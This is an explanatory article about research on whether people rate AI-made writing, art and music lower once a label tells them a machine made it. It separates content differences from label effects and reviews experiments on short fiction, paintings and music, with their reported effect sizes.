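# Double standards in judging AI-made and human-made creative work

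## What would count as a double standard in judging creative work?

Generative AI now produces text, pictures and music that people often cannot tell apart from human work, and researchers in psychology, computer science and literary studies have begun to measure how people judge this output. They often find that people rate a poem or a painting lower after learning that a machine made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, call this pattern a "human premium", since a work gains when people believe that a person made it. Sometimes the opposite seems to happen, and a picture or a novel attracts attention because a machine made it.

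Either pattern might be a double standard. In the ordinary sense, someone holds a double standard when they judge similar cases by different rules. For creative work, the cases must be alike in everything except the maker, and most of the difficulty is in making sure they are.

People who complain of a double standard may mean that the same work is judged differently depending on who is credited with it. For example, a reader might give a poem 5 out of 7 when it is credited to a human poet and 4 out of 7 when it is credited to a language model. Or they may mean that two comparable works are treated differently because AI made one and a person made the other. For example, a magazine might turn down an AI-written story and print a human-written one that is about as good, or a newspaper might review a novel because a program wrote it and ignore a comparable novel by a person.

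The claim about two works is much harder to establish, because somebody has to decide that one story is "about as good" as the other. If that person knows who wrote each story, that knowledge may have influenced the decision. Even if they don't know, the stories will still differ in plot, length, vocabulary and many other ways, any of which might explain why the magazine preferred one.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, raise this objection against much of the existing evidence on AI-made work. To address it, they use a "pure attribution design", in which the researcher keeps the text fixed and changes only the author's name. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown with no author line. They assigned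 participants at random, so the groups should not have differed in taste or in their opinion of computers, and any reliable gap in ratings had to come from the label.

Other researchers get the same control in different ways. In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 participants looked at pairs of AI-generated paintings, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. The experimenters reversed the labels for another group so that each painting appeared equally often under both. In music, researchers can play everyone the same recording and change only the composer's name. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* treats such experiments as the clearest evidence on the effect of labels.

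### Content, label and interaction

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues randomly labeled thirty paintings as human-made or AI-made, though all of them came from an AI art website. They left out human paintings because they could not confirm that the two sets were comparable without first running a separate rating study. Using only AI paintings let them isolate the effect of the label, but they could not learn whether people would have liked real human paintings more or less. Measuring both effects requires varying the work and the label independently.

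A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

rating = content + label + interaction

Content is a work's rating in the blind condition, where judges learn nothing about the maker. Label is the average amount a given label raises or lowers ratings across all works in the experiment. Interaction is the remainder, the amount by which the label's effect on a particular work differs from that average.

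The content difference is the gap between the ratings of AI-made and human-made works when raters aren't told who made them. The label effect is the change in a work's rating when only the stated maker changes. An AI penalty is a label effect in which a work is rated lower when it is labeled AI-made. A novelty premium is extra attention, praise or money that a work gets because a machine made it, whatever its quality.

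A label effect can cancel a content difference of similar size, so it matters to keep the two apart. Suppose blind readers give a human poem 4.5 and an AI poem 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and that a human label adds 0.2 to any poem's score while an AI label subtracts 0.4. The content difference is 0.5 in favour of the AI poem, and the label effect is 0.6 against it. If a researcher shows both poems with their true labels, the human poem scores 4.7 and the AI poem 4.6. The researcher might wrongly conclude from these similar scores that readers treat the two kinds of poem alike.

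The interaction term matters when a label affects some works more than others. If an AI label lowered a limerick's rating by 0.2 and an elegy's by 1.0, the average label effect would be −0.6, with an interaction of +0.4 for the limerick and −0.4 for the elegy. A label can also interact with a work's real origin. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they viewed AI-generated and real faces with a true label, a false label or none. One response, which researchers associate with re-evaluating what one has seen, was larger for falsely labelled faces than for unlabelled ones. With only real faces, or only true labels, the experiment could not have separated the effect of a mismatch between label and face from the effect of the label itself. The same reasoning applies to ratings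 of art, although this experiment measured brain responses to faces.

### An example with three conditions

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) gives a good worked example. It pairs passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with passages in the same styles by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Queneau's 1947 book *Exercises in Style* tells the same dull anecdote ninety-nine times. A man quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend advises him about a button on his overcoat. Haverals and Martin picked thirty of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a version without the letter "e". They then gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a one-line instruction for each style. They did not select or polish the results, except to cut phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version".

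The final sample was 556 people recruited online. Each person saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups, and the blind group saw no mention of AI.

| Condition | What readers saw | People | Choices | Share choosing the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | "A" and "B", no authors | 186 | 930 | 55.3% |
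| True labels | Each passage under its real author | 185 | 925 | 47.8% |
| False labels | The two authors swapped | 185 | 925 | 61.5% |

The label effect is the difference between the two labelled groups, 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points. Both groups chose between the same passages, so the passages cannot explain it. To compare the effect with those in other experiments, Haverals and Martin convert it to Cohen's h, an effect size that puts the difference between two percentages on a common scale. They get 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.37). By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

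Readers in the blind group saw no labels, so their choices serve as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, true labels lowered the GPT-4 share by 7.5 points (55.3 − 47.8) and false labels raised it by 6.2 points (61.5 − 55.3). This design can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans, because every reader with labels saw both at once. In the true-label group, the GPT-4 credit may have counted against one passage while Queneau's name counted in favour of the other, and the 7.5-point drop would combine both effects. An experimenter would have to show one work at a time to separate them.

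The figures fit the formula closely. Based on content, the GPT-4 share is 55.3%. The midpoint of the two labelled groups is 54.65%, which is 0.65 points lower and well within the margin of error, so the presence of labels did little on average. Which passage carried which label did affect readers, shifting the share by about 6.85 points in either direction from the midpoint.

In Haverals and Martin's study, the blind group had a slight but reliable preference for GPT-4's passages, and true labels eliminated it. The group that saw true labels chose GPT-4's passages 47.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Without the blind group for comparison, this result would have suggested that people don't much care who wrote what.

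The results varied widely between styles. In the blind condition, the GPT-4 passage won 87.1% of choices for "Logical analysis" and 3.3% for "Hesitation". For some styles, the two texts differed so much that no plausible label could have reversed the result. The label effect favoured the supposedly human passage in 25 of the 30 styles and the supposedly AI passage in the other five. The largest reversal was in the lipogram, which bans the letter "e". GPT-4 broke the rule nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 readers (38.7%) still chose its version, but only 6 of 33 (18.2%) did when it was labelled as Queneau's. Perhaps readers held a named author to the rule more strictly. But these groups are small, and with thirty styles to compare, a gap of that size in one of them could easily be luck.

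The wording of the labels is a more serious problem. Readers saw "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" against "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Naming an author and a translator suggests a book that somebody thought worth translating, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect literary prestige rather than a general preference for humans. Haverals and Martin acknowledge this and repeated the test with neutral wording, but only on language models acting as judges, which had shown a larger shift in the same direction. The effect was 14.0 points without the 8.3% of readers who had read the book, and 13.4 among people with no prior familiarity with it. Recognition of the text therefore doesn't explain the result, though respect for an unfamiliar but evidently published author still could.

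A blind condition is also not fully neutral. People who are not told who made a work may guess, and this perceived authorship can affect their ratings much as a label would. Haverals and Martin reduced that risk by not mentioning AI on the blind group's screens. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the story averaged 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line, on a combined scale of 1 to 7. The differences were too small to be reliable, but Todasco and Cesare had predicted that the blind version would fall in the middle, not last. They point out that deleting the author line removes the impression of a credited piece of writing as well as the information about the maker. Labels can also fail. In the same study, 43 of the 300 recruits could not correctly say afterwards who the author was supposed to be, and the analysis excluded them.

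### Penalties and premiums

An AI label can raise or lower people's opinion of a work, and either change counts as a label effect. Ada Lovelace, a British mathematician, expected opinion about machines to swing both ways. She worked with Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine but never completed it. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about the Engine with long notes of her own, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. The notes are famous for the sentence that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Just before it, she warned that people who meet a new subject tend first "to overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable". When they discover that they expected too much, they undervalue it "by a sort of natural reaction".

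The article *The Lovelace Effect*, about how people come to see machines as creative, takes this passage as a sign that Lovelace cared about what people would think of the Engine as well as what it could do. Her two stages resemble a novelty premium followed by an AI penalty, but only loosely. She was writing about beliefs in a machine's powers, not ratings of a work, and she offered the remark as an observation about human nature, without evidence.

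The two effects can also overlap. A reporter may write about a portrait because a program painted it, and a visitor who has read the article may like the portrait less for the same reason. The effect on visitors is easier to study, because an experimenter can show half of them a false label. A newspaper covers a portrait knowing who made it, and nobody can observe the coverage that the identical portrait would have had under a painter's name. Evidence for a novelty premium in the press therefore tends to rest on comparisons between different works, and it is hard to decide whether two works are about as good.

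### What a rating measures

The measured effect of labeling a work as human-made can depend on what people are asked to rate. Bellaiche and colleagues asked 149 people how much they liked each painting, how beautiful it was, how profound or meaningful it was, and how much money it would be worth. The human label raised all four scores. In Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, the effect was 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. The effect on worth was more than three times as large as the effect on liking, although the same people rated the same paintings.

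Whether human or AI work is rated higher can depend on the scale, so there may be no single answer to which is better. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies that record where people look, describes a comparison of Tibetan illustrations in which viewers rated human drawings higher for cultural authenticity and emotional depth but valued AI images for their novelty and visual fantasy. Because the viewers compared different works, the study can't isolate the effect of labeling a work as human-made or AI-made.

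The wording of some questions also makes the maker relevant. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed students 24 AI-generated religious pictures, told one group that art students had made them and another that AI had, and asked both groups eleven questions. Several were about the pictures themselves, such as their use of space. One was about how sincere the pictures were, which seems hard to answer without some view of who made them. A viewer who thinks machines cannot mean anything, and who marks the AI pictures down for sincerity, may be applying one standard consistently. Philosophers disagree about whether the maker should count in this way. A lower mark for use of space is harder to defend, because the space in the picture is the same whoever arranged it.

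## How much does an AI label lower the rating of the same work?

Telling readers that AI wrote a short piece of writing lowers their rating of it by about 6%, or roughly a third of a point on a scale of 1 to 7. The best evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers preregistered all sixteen, filing a plan for each before they collected the data.

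### Sixteen experiments on short texts

Each person read one text and rated it. In fifteen of the experiments, ChatGPT had written every text, and the researchers told some readers that ChatGPT was the author and others that a person was. In the early experiments, readers rated how creative and how good the text was and how much they enjoyed it, each from 1 to 7. Most of the later ones used a single measure of appeal.

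The supposed human author was "a poet" in the first experiment and "a participant in a prior study" in all the others. A study participant has no literary reputation, so prestige, which may have helped Queneau in Haverals and Martin's experiment, can't explain much of the penalty here.

However, every text in these experiments was labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The penalty is the difference in ratings between the two labels, and some of it may come from the human label raising ratings.

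The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across the sixteen experiments, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches. At that rate, a story that would score 5 out of 7 with a human label would score about 4.7 with an AI label. Novamag's *The authenticity penalty* gives the pooled effect as −0.327. This is probably in points on the seven-point scale, because 0.327 is 6.2% of 5.3, and average ratings from readers who believed the author was human were mostly close to 5.

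Results vary a good deal around the average. The table shows how much people enjoyed the texts in three of the early experiments. ChatGPT wrote all of the texts.

| What people read | Told a person wrote it | Told ChatGPT wrote it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person poem | 4.68 | 4.64 | −0.04 |
| First-person poem | 4.99 | 4.58 | −0.41 |
| Third-person story | 5.01 | 4.77 | −0.24 |
| First-person story | 5.32 | 4.89 | −0.43 |
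| Story with human characters | 5.11 | 4.73 | −0.38 |
| Story with animal characters | 4.91 | 4.61 | −0.30 |
| Story with alien characters | 4.55 | 4.56 | +0.01 |

A gap of 0.3 points means that believing ChatGPT, rather than a person, wrote a story lowers its average rating by as much as if thirty out of a hundred readers each took off one point and the other seventy changed nothing.

Ratings vary between readers by much more than this 0.3-point gap. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was between 1.1 and 1.7 points in these early experiments. Dividing 0.3 by a typical standard deviation of 1.4 gives a Cohen's d of about 0.2, a small effect. If one reader is picked at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human will give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, with ties split evenly, compared with 50 if the label made no difference. In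 the experiment with first-person and third-person stories, the label accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

Even so, the label matters about as much as some choices writers make. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote a prose version and a verse version on each of three subjects. Among readers who believed a person wrote them, the verse scored 0.33 points lower than the prose for quality and 0.31 lower for enjoyment. The AI label lowered ratings of the same texts by an average of 0.20 points for quality and 0.29 for enjoyment. In another experiment, people enjoyed a story about New York City about half a point more than one about a grandmother, and the AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.38 points.

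An experiment needs about 320 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size (Cohen's d of 0.22). Todasco and Cesare had only about 85 per condition, which may be why they could not distinguish their gap of 0.20 points from chance. Their result doesn't conflict with the larger experiments, since 0.20 points is not far below the average that Raj and colleagues found.

### Attempts to shrink the penalty

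In most of the sixteen experiments, the researchers looked for conditions that would shrink or increase the penalty. Their first paper on the subject, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had suggested that some might exist. Most of the penalty for poems in that paper came from those written in the first person. Readers may take "I regret" in a poem as a claim to a human experience, so it would make sense for them to mind more when a machine wrote it. The researchers also found signs that the penalty was larger among women and smaller among people who knew AI tools well.

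Raj and colleagues withdrew that paper in June 2024, and their later experiments gave these patterns little support. They had ChatGPT write stories in two versions that differed only in the narrator. The AI label lowered creativity and quality ratings by about 0.2 points in both versions. Enjoyment fell further for the first-person version, as it had with the poems, but this time the difference between versions could have been due to chance. Across all the experiments, neither demographic traits nor familiarity with AI consistently changed the size of the penalty.

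The effect of character type also varied between tests. Raj and colleagues predicted that readers would penalise AI more for stories about humans than for stories about animals or aliens. In their first test, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, and it disappeared for ratings of enjoyment. They then rewrote the stories to make the animals and aliens less like people, added robots, and ran the test again with 3,510 people. This time the penalty was no longer smaller for aliens, and for creativity and quality it was larger for stories about animals than for stories about humans.

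Varying the form and the mood made little difference either. The experiment that compared verse with prose also used neutral, happy and sad subjects, which gave six texts with three ratings each. The AI label lowered 17 of the 18 average ratings, all except the quality rating of the neutral prose piece.

In another experiment, Raj and colleagues asked 3,590 people to rate a text either for its artistry or for its objective quality and coherence. They expected a smaller penalty for the AI label in the second group, because earlier research had found that people object less to algorithms in practical matters. The penalty was about the same in both groups.

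The next five experiments tried to change how people saw the AI. In one, some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, its cognitive abilities or, for comparison, quantum computing. Others rated the text before reading any article. The penalty did not differ reliably between these groups.

Raj and colleagues also gave the AI human traits such as a name and a gender, and later a picture. In the first test with a picture, readers rated the text clearly lower when it was credited to the humanised AI, but no lower when it was credited to a plainly described AI. That result alone might have led the researchers to report that humanising an AI provokes a backlash, but two repeats, the second with even more human language, did not reproduce the difference.

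They also considered whether an AI label gives readers mixed feelings rather than a lower opinion. They asked people to rate a text's good qualities (P) and its bad qualities (N) separately on four-point scales, and combined the answers with a standard formula:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

A reader who gives 4 for the text's good qualities and 4 for its bad ones gets the maximum ambivalence score, 4. A reader who gives 4 for the good qualities and 1 for the bad scores −0.5. In two experiments, with 423 and 1,280 people, the AI label lowered the text's appeal but did not raise ambivalence.

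Finally, the researchers told some readers that a person had written the text with an AI model. These readers marked it down about as much as a text credited to AI alone.

The last experiment tested whether the label had lowered ratings in the others only by drawing attention to faults in ChatGPT's writing. Raj and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's texts with five stories that had won the *Writer's Digest* short story competition between 2018 and 2022. They told some of the 1,572 readers that an AI model had written the story, others that a person had written it with an AI model, and the rest that a person had written it alone. The AI label lowered appeal by 0.393 points and the joint label by 0.390. The penalty for these prize-winning human stories was at least as large as the average for ChatGPT's texts.

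Researchers tried many ways to shrink the penalty ("We threw everything at it," Berg told the Michigan business school), but their failure to find one that worked is weaker evidence than the penalty itself. Each test of a remedy compares two gaps, which takes far more people than measuring one. An experiment with 900 people in four groups and a standard deviation of 1.3 points can measure a change in the penalty only to within about 0.34 points, which is as large as the penalty. The smaller experiments could easily have missed a remedy that halved it. The comparison between the AI label and the joint label was more precise, to within about 0.16 points, so a human co-author probably does not halve the penalty.

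### When the real author varies too

Each of the sixteen experiments used only texts by ChatGPT or only texts by people, so Raj and colleagues could not compare the effect of the label with the difference between AI and human texts.

In an early pair of experiments, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave everyone the same stories by a human author but told some readers that an AI had written them. When a story was set in the present day, those readers felt less absorbed in it than the others did.

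Rachel Son and colleagues then varied the real author as well as the label, using scripts by people and by a chatbot in a May 2023 survey of 260 US adults. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better*, readers followed and engaged with both kinds about equally, but enjoyed a script more when they thought a person had written it. The label affected enjoyment and perceived quality more than the script itself did. With so few people, both estimates are rough.

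In a 2024 study in the *Journal of Communication*, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu took stories in two versions, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and swapped the labels for some readers. They measured how absorbed readers became, which researchers call transportation, and how much readers argued with the story in their heads. Readers gave lower ratings to anything labelled as AI-written, whoever had written it, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). The ChatGPT stories were about as persuasive as the human ones but less absorbing, so human writers had an advantage apart from the label.

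Two years later, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found that the advantage in the text had reversed. In their experiment in *Judgment and Decision Making*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told each reader either that a person wrote the story or that AI did, and for some readers this was false.

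Readers rated the AI-written stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). A human label raised ratings by about 3%. AI-written stories with a human label got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The experiment in the preprint, *Bot or not*, had 1,498 participants, fewer than in the published version, and both effects went in the same direction.

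In this experiment, the label affected ratings less than the content did, so accurate labels would shrink the AI stories' lead without removing it. Suppose that, averaged across both labels, human stories score 5.00 out of 7 for quality and AI stories 5.30, and that every story scores 3% higher when labelled as human than when labelled as AI. A human story labelled as human would then score about 5.07 and an AI story labelled as AI about 5.22, roughly half the original gap. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, by contrast, accurate labels removed GPT-4's lead entirely.

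The example assumes that the label affects both kinds of story equally. The size of the AI stories' lead also depends heavily on which stories the researchers chose, because three on each side is a small sample. Stronger human stories might have reversed the lead. The choice of stories matters less for the label effect, because each story was compared with itself under the other label.

Chu and Liu's results differ from Sears and Weisberg's on which stories are better, but not on the effect of the AI label. Better AI models may explain some of the difference, but the two experiments also used different stories and questions.

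Sears and Weisberg found a 3% penalty, about half the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found. On a story rated 5 out of 7, a 3% penalty is 0.15 points. Both experiments used ordinary online readers and short fiction, so the gap gives some idea of how much the penalty can vary between similar tests.

### Pictures

The broadest evidence for visual art comes from a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025). It pooled experiments from January 2017 to September 2024 on how people respond to art when they know that AI was involved, and sorted the measurements into three groups by the part of the experience of art they concern.

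| Kind of response | Studies | Separate effects | Pooled effect of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory (how the picture looks) | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotional (feelings and liking) | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning (what the picture conveys) | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.2) is 0.3 points and a moderate one (0.5) is 0.75 points. A viewer who learns that AI made a picture would like it slightly less and find it noticeably less meaningful. The d values of 0.2 and 0.5 are conventional, and the pooled effects may be somewhat above or below them.

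The claim that an AI label changes how people perceive colour and brightness has the least evidence behind it, although a February 2026 headline described the bias as deep enough to do so. The claim rests on only six studies, and people who dislike a picture may mark it down on every question, including questions about its colours, without seeing the colours differently.

Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment with AI-made paintings shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since the label affected ratings of profundity more than liking or beauty. In a second study, they asked new questions, including how much of a story people saw in each painting and how much effort they thought had gone into it, and again found higher ratings for paintings labelled as human-made. Their paper falls within the period covered by de Rooij's meta-analysis, so it may well be included there and should not count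 as separate confirmation.

Bellaiche and colleagues also showed each person paintings with both labels, while Raj and colleagues gave each reader a single text with a single label. A person who sees "AI-created" on one painting and "Human-created" on the next may guess what the experiment is about or think harder about the difference. Either could make the rating gap larger than if each person saw only one painting.

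The evidence is mixed on whether writing also shows a larger effect on meaning. In their experiment with first-person and third-person stories, Raj and colleagues also asked how meaningful the story was and how much it was worth. Converting their correlations into Cohen's d gives about 0.26 for meaningfulness, 0.18 for quality and 0.14 for worth. In their next experiment, with human, animal and alien characters, the effects were 0.17 for meaningfulness, 0.19 for quality and 0.12 for worth. By contrast, worth showed the largest effect in Bellaiche and colleagues' first study of paintings. People may think about the price of a painting and the price of a short online story quite differently.

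De Rooij found that the size of the effect varied with the age of the viewers, the style of the art, the source of the images and the situation in which people saw them. De Rooij reads the age result as a sign of a shift between generations. Researchers would need to follow the same people over several years to confirm this, because a gap between younger and older viewers at one time could also come from age itself. Meta-analyses also often test such differences by comparing separate experiments, and those with younger viewers may differ in other ways, such as their pictures or questions.

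Even after allowing for these features, results varied between studies by more than chance would produce. De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be "structural", meaning a fixed part of how people respond to art. Because of this variation, the pooled average is a poor prediction for any single case. If a gallery puts an AI label on one abstract print, the print's rating might drop much more than average, or hardly at all.

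A pooled average can also be too high if journals prefer to publish experiments that find an effect, because the unpublished ones never reach the meta-analysis. Raj and colleagues' series is less exposed to this problem because they reported all sixteen experiments together, including those with weak or contradictory results. They left out one pilot, which had used non-fiction as well as creative writing, and found that including it gave similar results. But all sixteen experiments came from one team and one online panel, whereas De Rooij's set covers many studies and many kinds of picture.

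### Short works, paid readers and older models

Raj and colleagues recruited readers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them between $1.00 and $1.75 to read a short text and answer questions. They excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks. Dolan (2026) notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that Prolific users tend to be fairly comfortable with technology, that the bias might look different in visual art or music, and that attitudes could change as AI writing becomes familiar.

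Paid participants on Prolific also don't encounter a story the way ordinary readers do. They didn't choose it, hear about it from a friend or pay for it, and the researchers stated the author plainly so that they would notice the label. Someone browsing a bookshop might miss a line about AI on the copyright page, so the label would have no effect. They might also feel deceived if they found out halfway through, a reaction that a short online experiment doesn't measure.

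Another limit is that neither the sixteen experiments nor the ones that varied the real author followed readers through a long work. A reader who spends ten hours with a novel has much more to judge than its label, so the label's effect might fade. It could also grow if the reader keeps looking for signs of a machine.

The models in these experiments are old. Raj and colleagues began with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and moved to GPT-4 later that year. The models' age weakens any claim about whether AI writes better or worse than people, but it matters less for the label effect, which depends on what readers believe about the author. The prize-winning stories received the full rating penalty from the AI label, although no AI had written them.

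Readers' beliefs about AI may have changed since then, however. In March 2023, ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, and many people in the first experiment had probably never read a story by a machine. The penalty did not fade over the next fifteen months, and Sears and Weisberg still found one in their 2026 paper. Their smaller figure might mean that the penalty is shrinking, or it might only reflect their choice of six stories. Researchers could find out by repeating one of the original experiments with the same texts and labels but new readers.

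## For which works and which audiences does the label matter less?

The AI penalty is much less consistent for music than for short fiction. Some researchers told listeners different things about who composed a piece and found no difference in ratings, while others found clearly lower ratings for music labeled as AI-made. Differences in the music and the listeners may explain part of the disagreement, but much of it probably comes from experiments too small to detect an effect as modest as the one for writing.

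### Three experiments that found no penalty

In 2016, Pasquier and colleagues asked people to rate recordings of live string-quartet performances, some of pieces composed by people and others of pieces composed by computers. What listeners learned about the composer had no significant effect on their ratings, according to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025).

*Artificial intelligence became Beethoven* (Tigre Moura and Maw, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which 86 people listened to AI-composed songs. Some were told that a person had written the songs and others that AI had, and their ratings did not differ significantly. In the paper's online survey of 446 people, most took a negative view of AI music and had little intention of buying it. People may therefore object to AI music in general without rating a song lower when they are told AI wrote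 it.

In 2023, Zlatkov, Ens and Pasquier had 163 people rank ten excerpts, five composed by people and five by computers, drawn at random from a set of 30. Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music* reports that participants showed no bias against the computer-composed music after learning who had composed which excerpts. Participants who knew more about computers were no more lenient than the rest.

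Listeners who have already formed an opinion of an excerpt may want to stay consistent, so asking for their judgment after a reveal could hide a penalty. But Tubadji and colleagues (2021) also had people rate the same pieces before and after learning who composed them, and the AI-made pieces lost favour.

### Electronic, classical and pop music

*AI composer bias* (Shank, Stefanik and colleagues, 2023) suggests that whether the label matters depends on genre. Shank and colleagues told listeners that a piece of electronic music was by an AI or by a person, and the label did not affect how much they liked it. The researchers suspected that electronic music already sounds machine-made, so an AI label changes little. When they repeated the experiment with classical excerpts, which listeners had been less likely to attribute to AI, people liked the music less if it was labelled as AI-made.

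Comparing genres within one experiment is more reliable than comparing results across experiments, because the experiment that found no penalty for electronic music may have missed a small one. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, tested 1,248 German-speaking listeners of pop and electronic dance music, varying both the songs' real origin and whether listeners were told it. Disclosure made people less keen to hear an AI song again, and the drop came mainly from the pop listeners, according to the researchers' *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In another experiment, with 425 people and only electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings, whether or not the songs had vocals.

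Both results fit the idea that the label matters less for electronic music, but other experiments don't. Suqi Chia, Andree Hartanto and Eddie Tong made eight pop songs with Suno, a program that generates songs from a written prompt, and played a 30-second extract of each to students in Singapore. They credited half the songs to a human-sounding composer such as Victoria Moore and the rest to an AI-sounding one such as TuneSoft. The AI label did not lower liking, and the 64 students in the analysis reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy for the songs labelled as AI, according to Hedrih (2025), in *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*.

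The clearest penalty for classical music comes from an experiment on performers. In *AI Performer Bias*, Giombini, Ansani and colleagues (2025) showed 120 people videos of three piano pieces, each in two versions with identical sound. In one, a professional pianist pretended to play, and in the other, the piano played by itself, supposedly controlled by an AI. Viewers found the pianist's version more likeable and engaging, and rated its quality higher. When asked how the versions differed, they described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics that did not exist.

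The viewers' invented differences suggest that the videos changed what people thought they heard. But the label wasn't the only difference between the two versions. Only one showed a person at the keyboard, so some of the gap could come from the pleasure of watching somebody play.

### Liking a song and wanting to hear it again

Hearing a song may weaken the penalty for its AI label. Edelblum and Poe (2026), in *Liking Without Endorsing*, found that people expect to enjoy AI music less than human music, but that the gap shrinks once they hear it. Asked in general terms, 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. After listening for 60 seconds, people rated a song labelled as AI about as highly as the same song labelled as human-made, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). The researchers did not find the same convergence with poetry.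 Edelblum and Poe think music affects feelings so directly that listeners rely less on what they know about its author.

Their listeners were still less willing to replay or share the AI songs. This may help explain why only one of the two experiments by Friedrichsen and colleagues found a penalty. That experiment asked people whether they would listen again, while the other asked them to evaluate the music. The two experiments also used different genres, however, so we can't attribute the different results entirely to the change of question.

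Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, found a similar split between two questions. They played 152 people two calm pieces and two upbeat ones. In each pair, Suno made one piece and a professional producer made the other. One group saw true labels, another saw false labels and a third saw none. The table shows how many preferred the Suno piece.

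| Labels | Calm pair | Upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| True | 41% | 37% |
| False | 72% | 50% |
| None | 69% | 39% |

False labels raised Suno's share by 31 points for the calm pair and 13 for the upbeat one. When people judged which piece better conveyed the intended mood, the labels made no reliable difference, and between 53% and 63% of each group chose the producer's music. But with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on those judgments.

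Even when the label doesn't affect how much people like the music, it may change other parts of listening. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played 300 people eight short piano pieces and asked whether they had imagined a story. Listeners imagined one for 57% of the pieces labelled as human and 50% of those labelled as AI. They also rated their stories slightly less engaging under the AI label (3.23 against 3.42 on a six-point scale). Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no reliable difference to either measure.

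### Attitudes to AI

Stammer and colleagues ran the most detailed test of which listeners mind the label. They used the music generators Suno and Stable Audio to make 76 instrumental tracks in 15 styles, from bossa nova to doom metal. They randomly assigned 178 people to three groups. They told 56 people that AI had composed the music, 63 that it came from film soundtracks, and 59 that some pieces were by people and some by AI. Each person rated how much they liked 18 tracks, from 1 to 5, and how strongly they felt nine emotions, from 0 to 100.

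| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People like the tracks less when they know AI made them | Supported against the soundtrack group (2.88 against 3.18), but the "human or AI" group gave 2.87 |
| They also feel less emotion | Supported when averaged by track (23.4 against 28.8), but not when averaged by listener |
| The label's effect depends on genre | Not supported |
| People with a better opinion of AI like the tracks more and feel more | Supported |
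| Personality, musical taste, reasons for listening and expertise also matter | Not supported, apart from slightly lower liking among more neurotic people |
| People like tracks more when they sound human-made | Supported |
| Tracks that sound human-made also arouse stronger emotion | Supported |
| Soul and jazz sound more human than electronic styles | Not supported overall; styles differed only among Suno's tracks |

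The first result is ambiguous because the researchers only implied that a person had composed the music, by using the word "soundtrack." Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to like film music, so the gap of 0.30 points may reflect a preference for soundtracks rather than a penalty for AI. Listeners who were told that the tracks might be by a person or by AI gave the same ratings as the AI group. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that merely mentioning the possibility of AI lowers ratings.

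Listeners' attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music. The correlation was 0.37, which means attitude accounts for about 14% of the differences in liking between listeners. After Stammer and colleagues adjusted for attitude, personality and musical background, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups fell to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes matter more than information about the composer.

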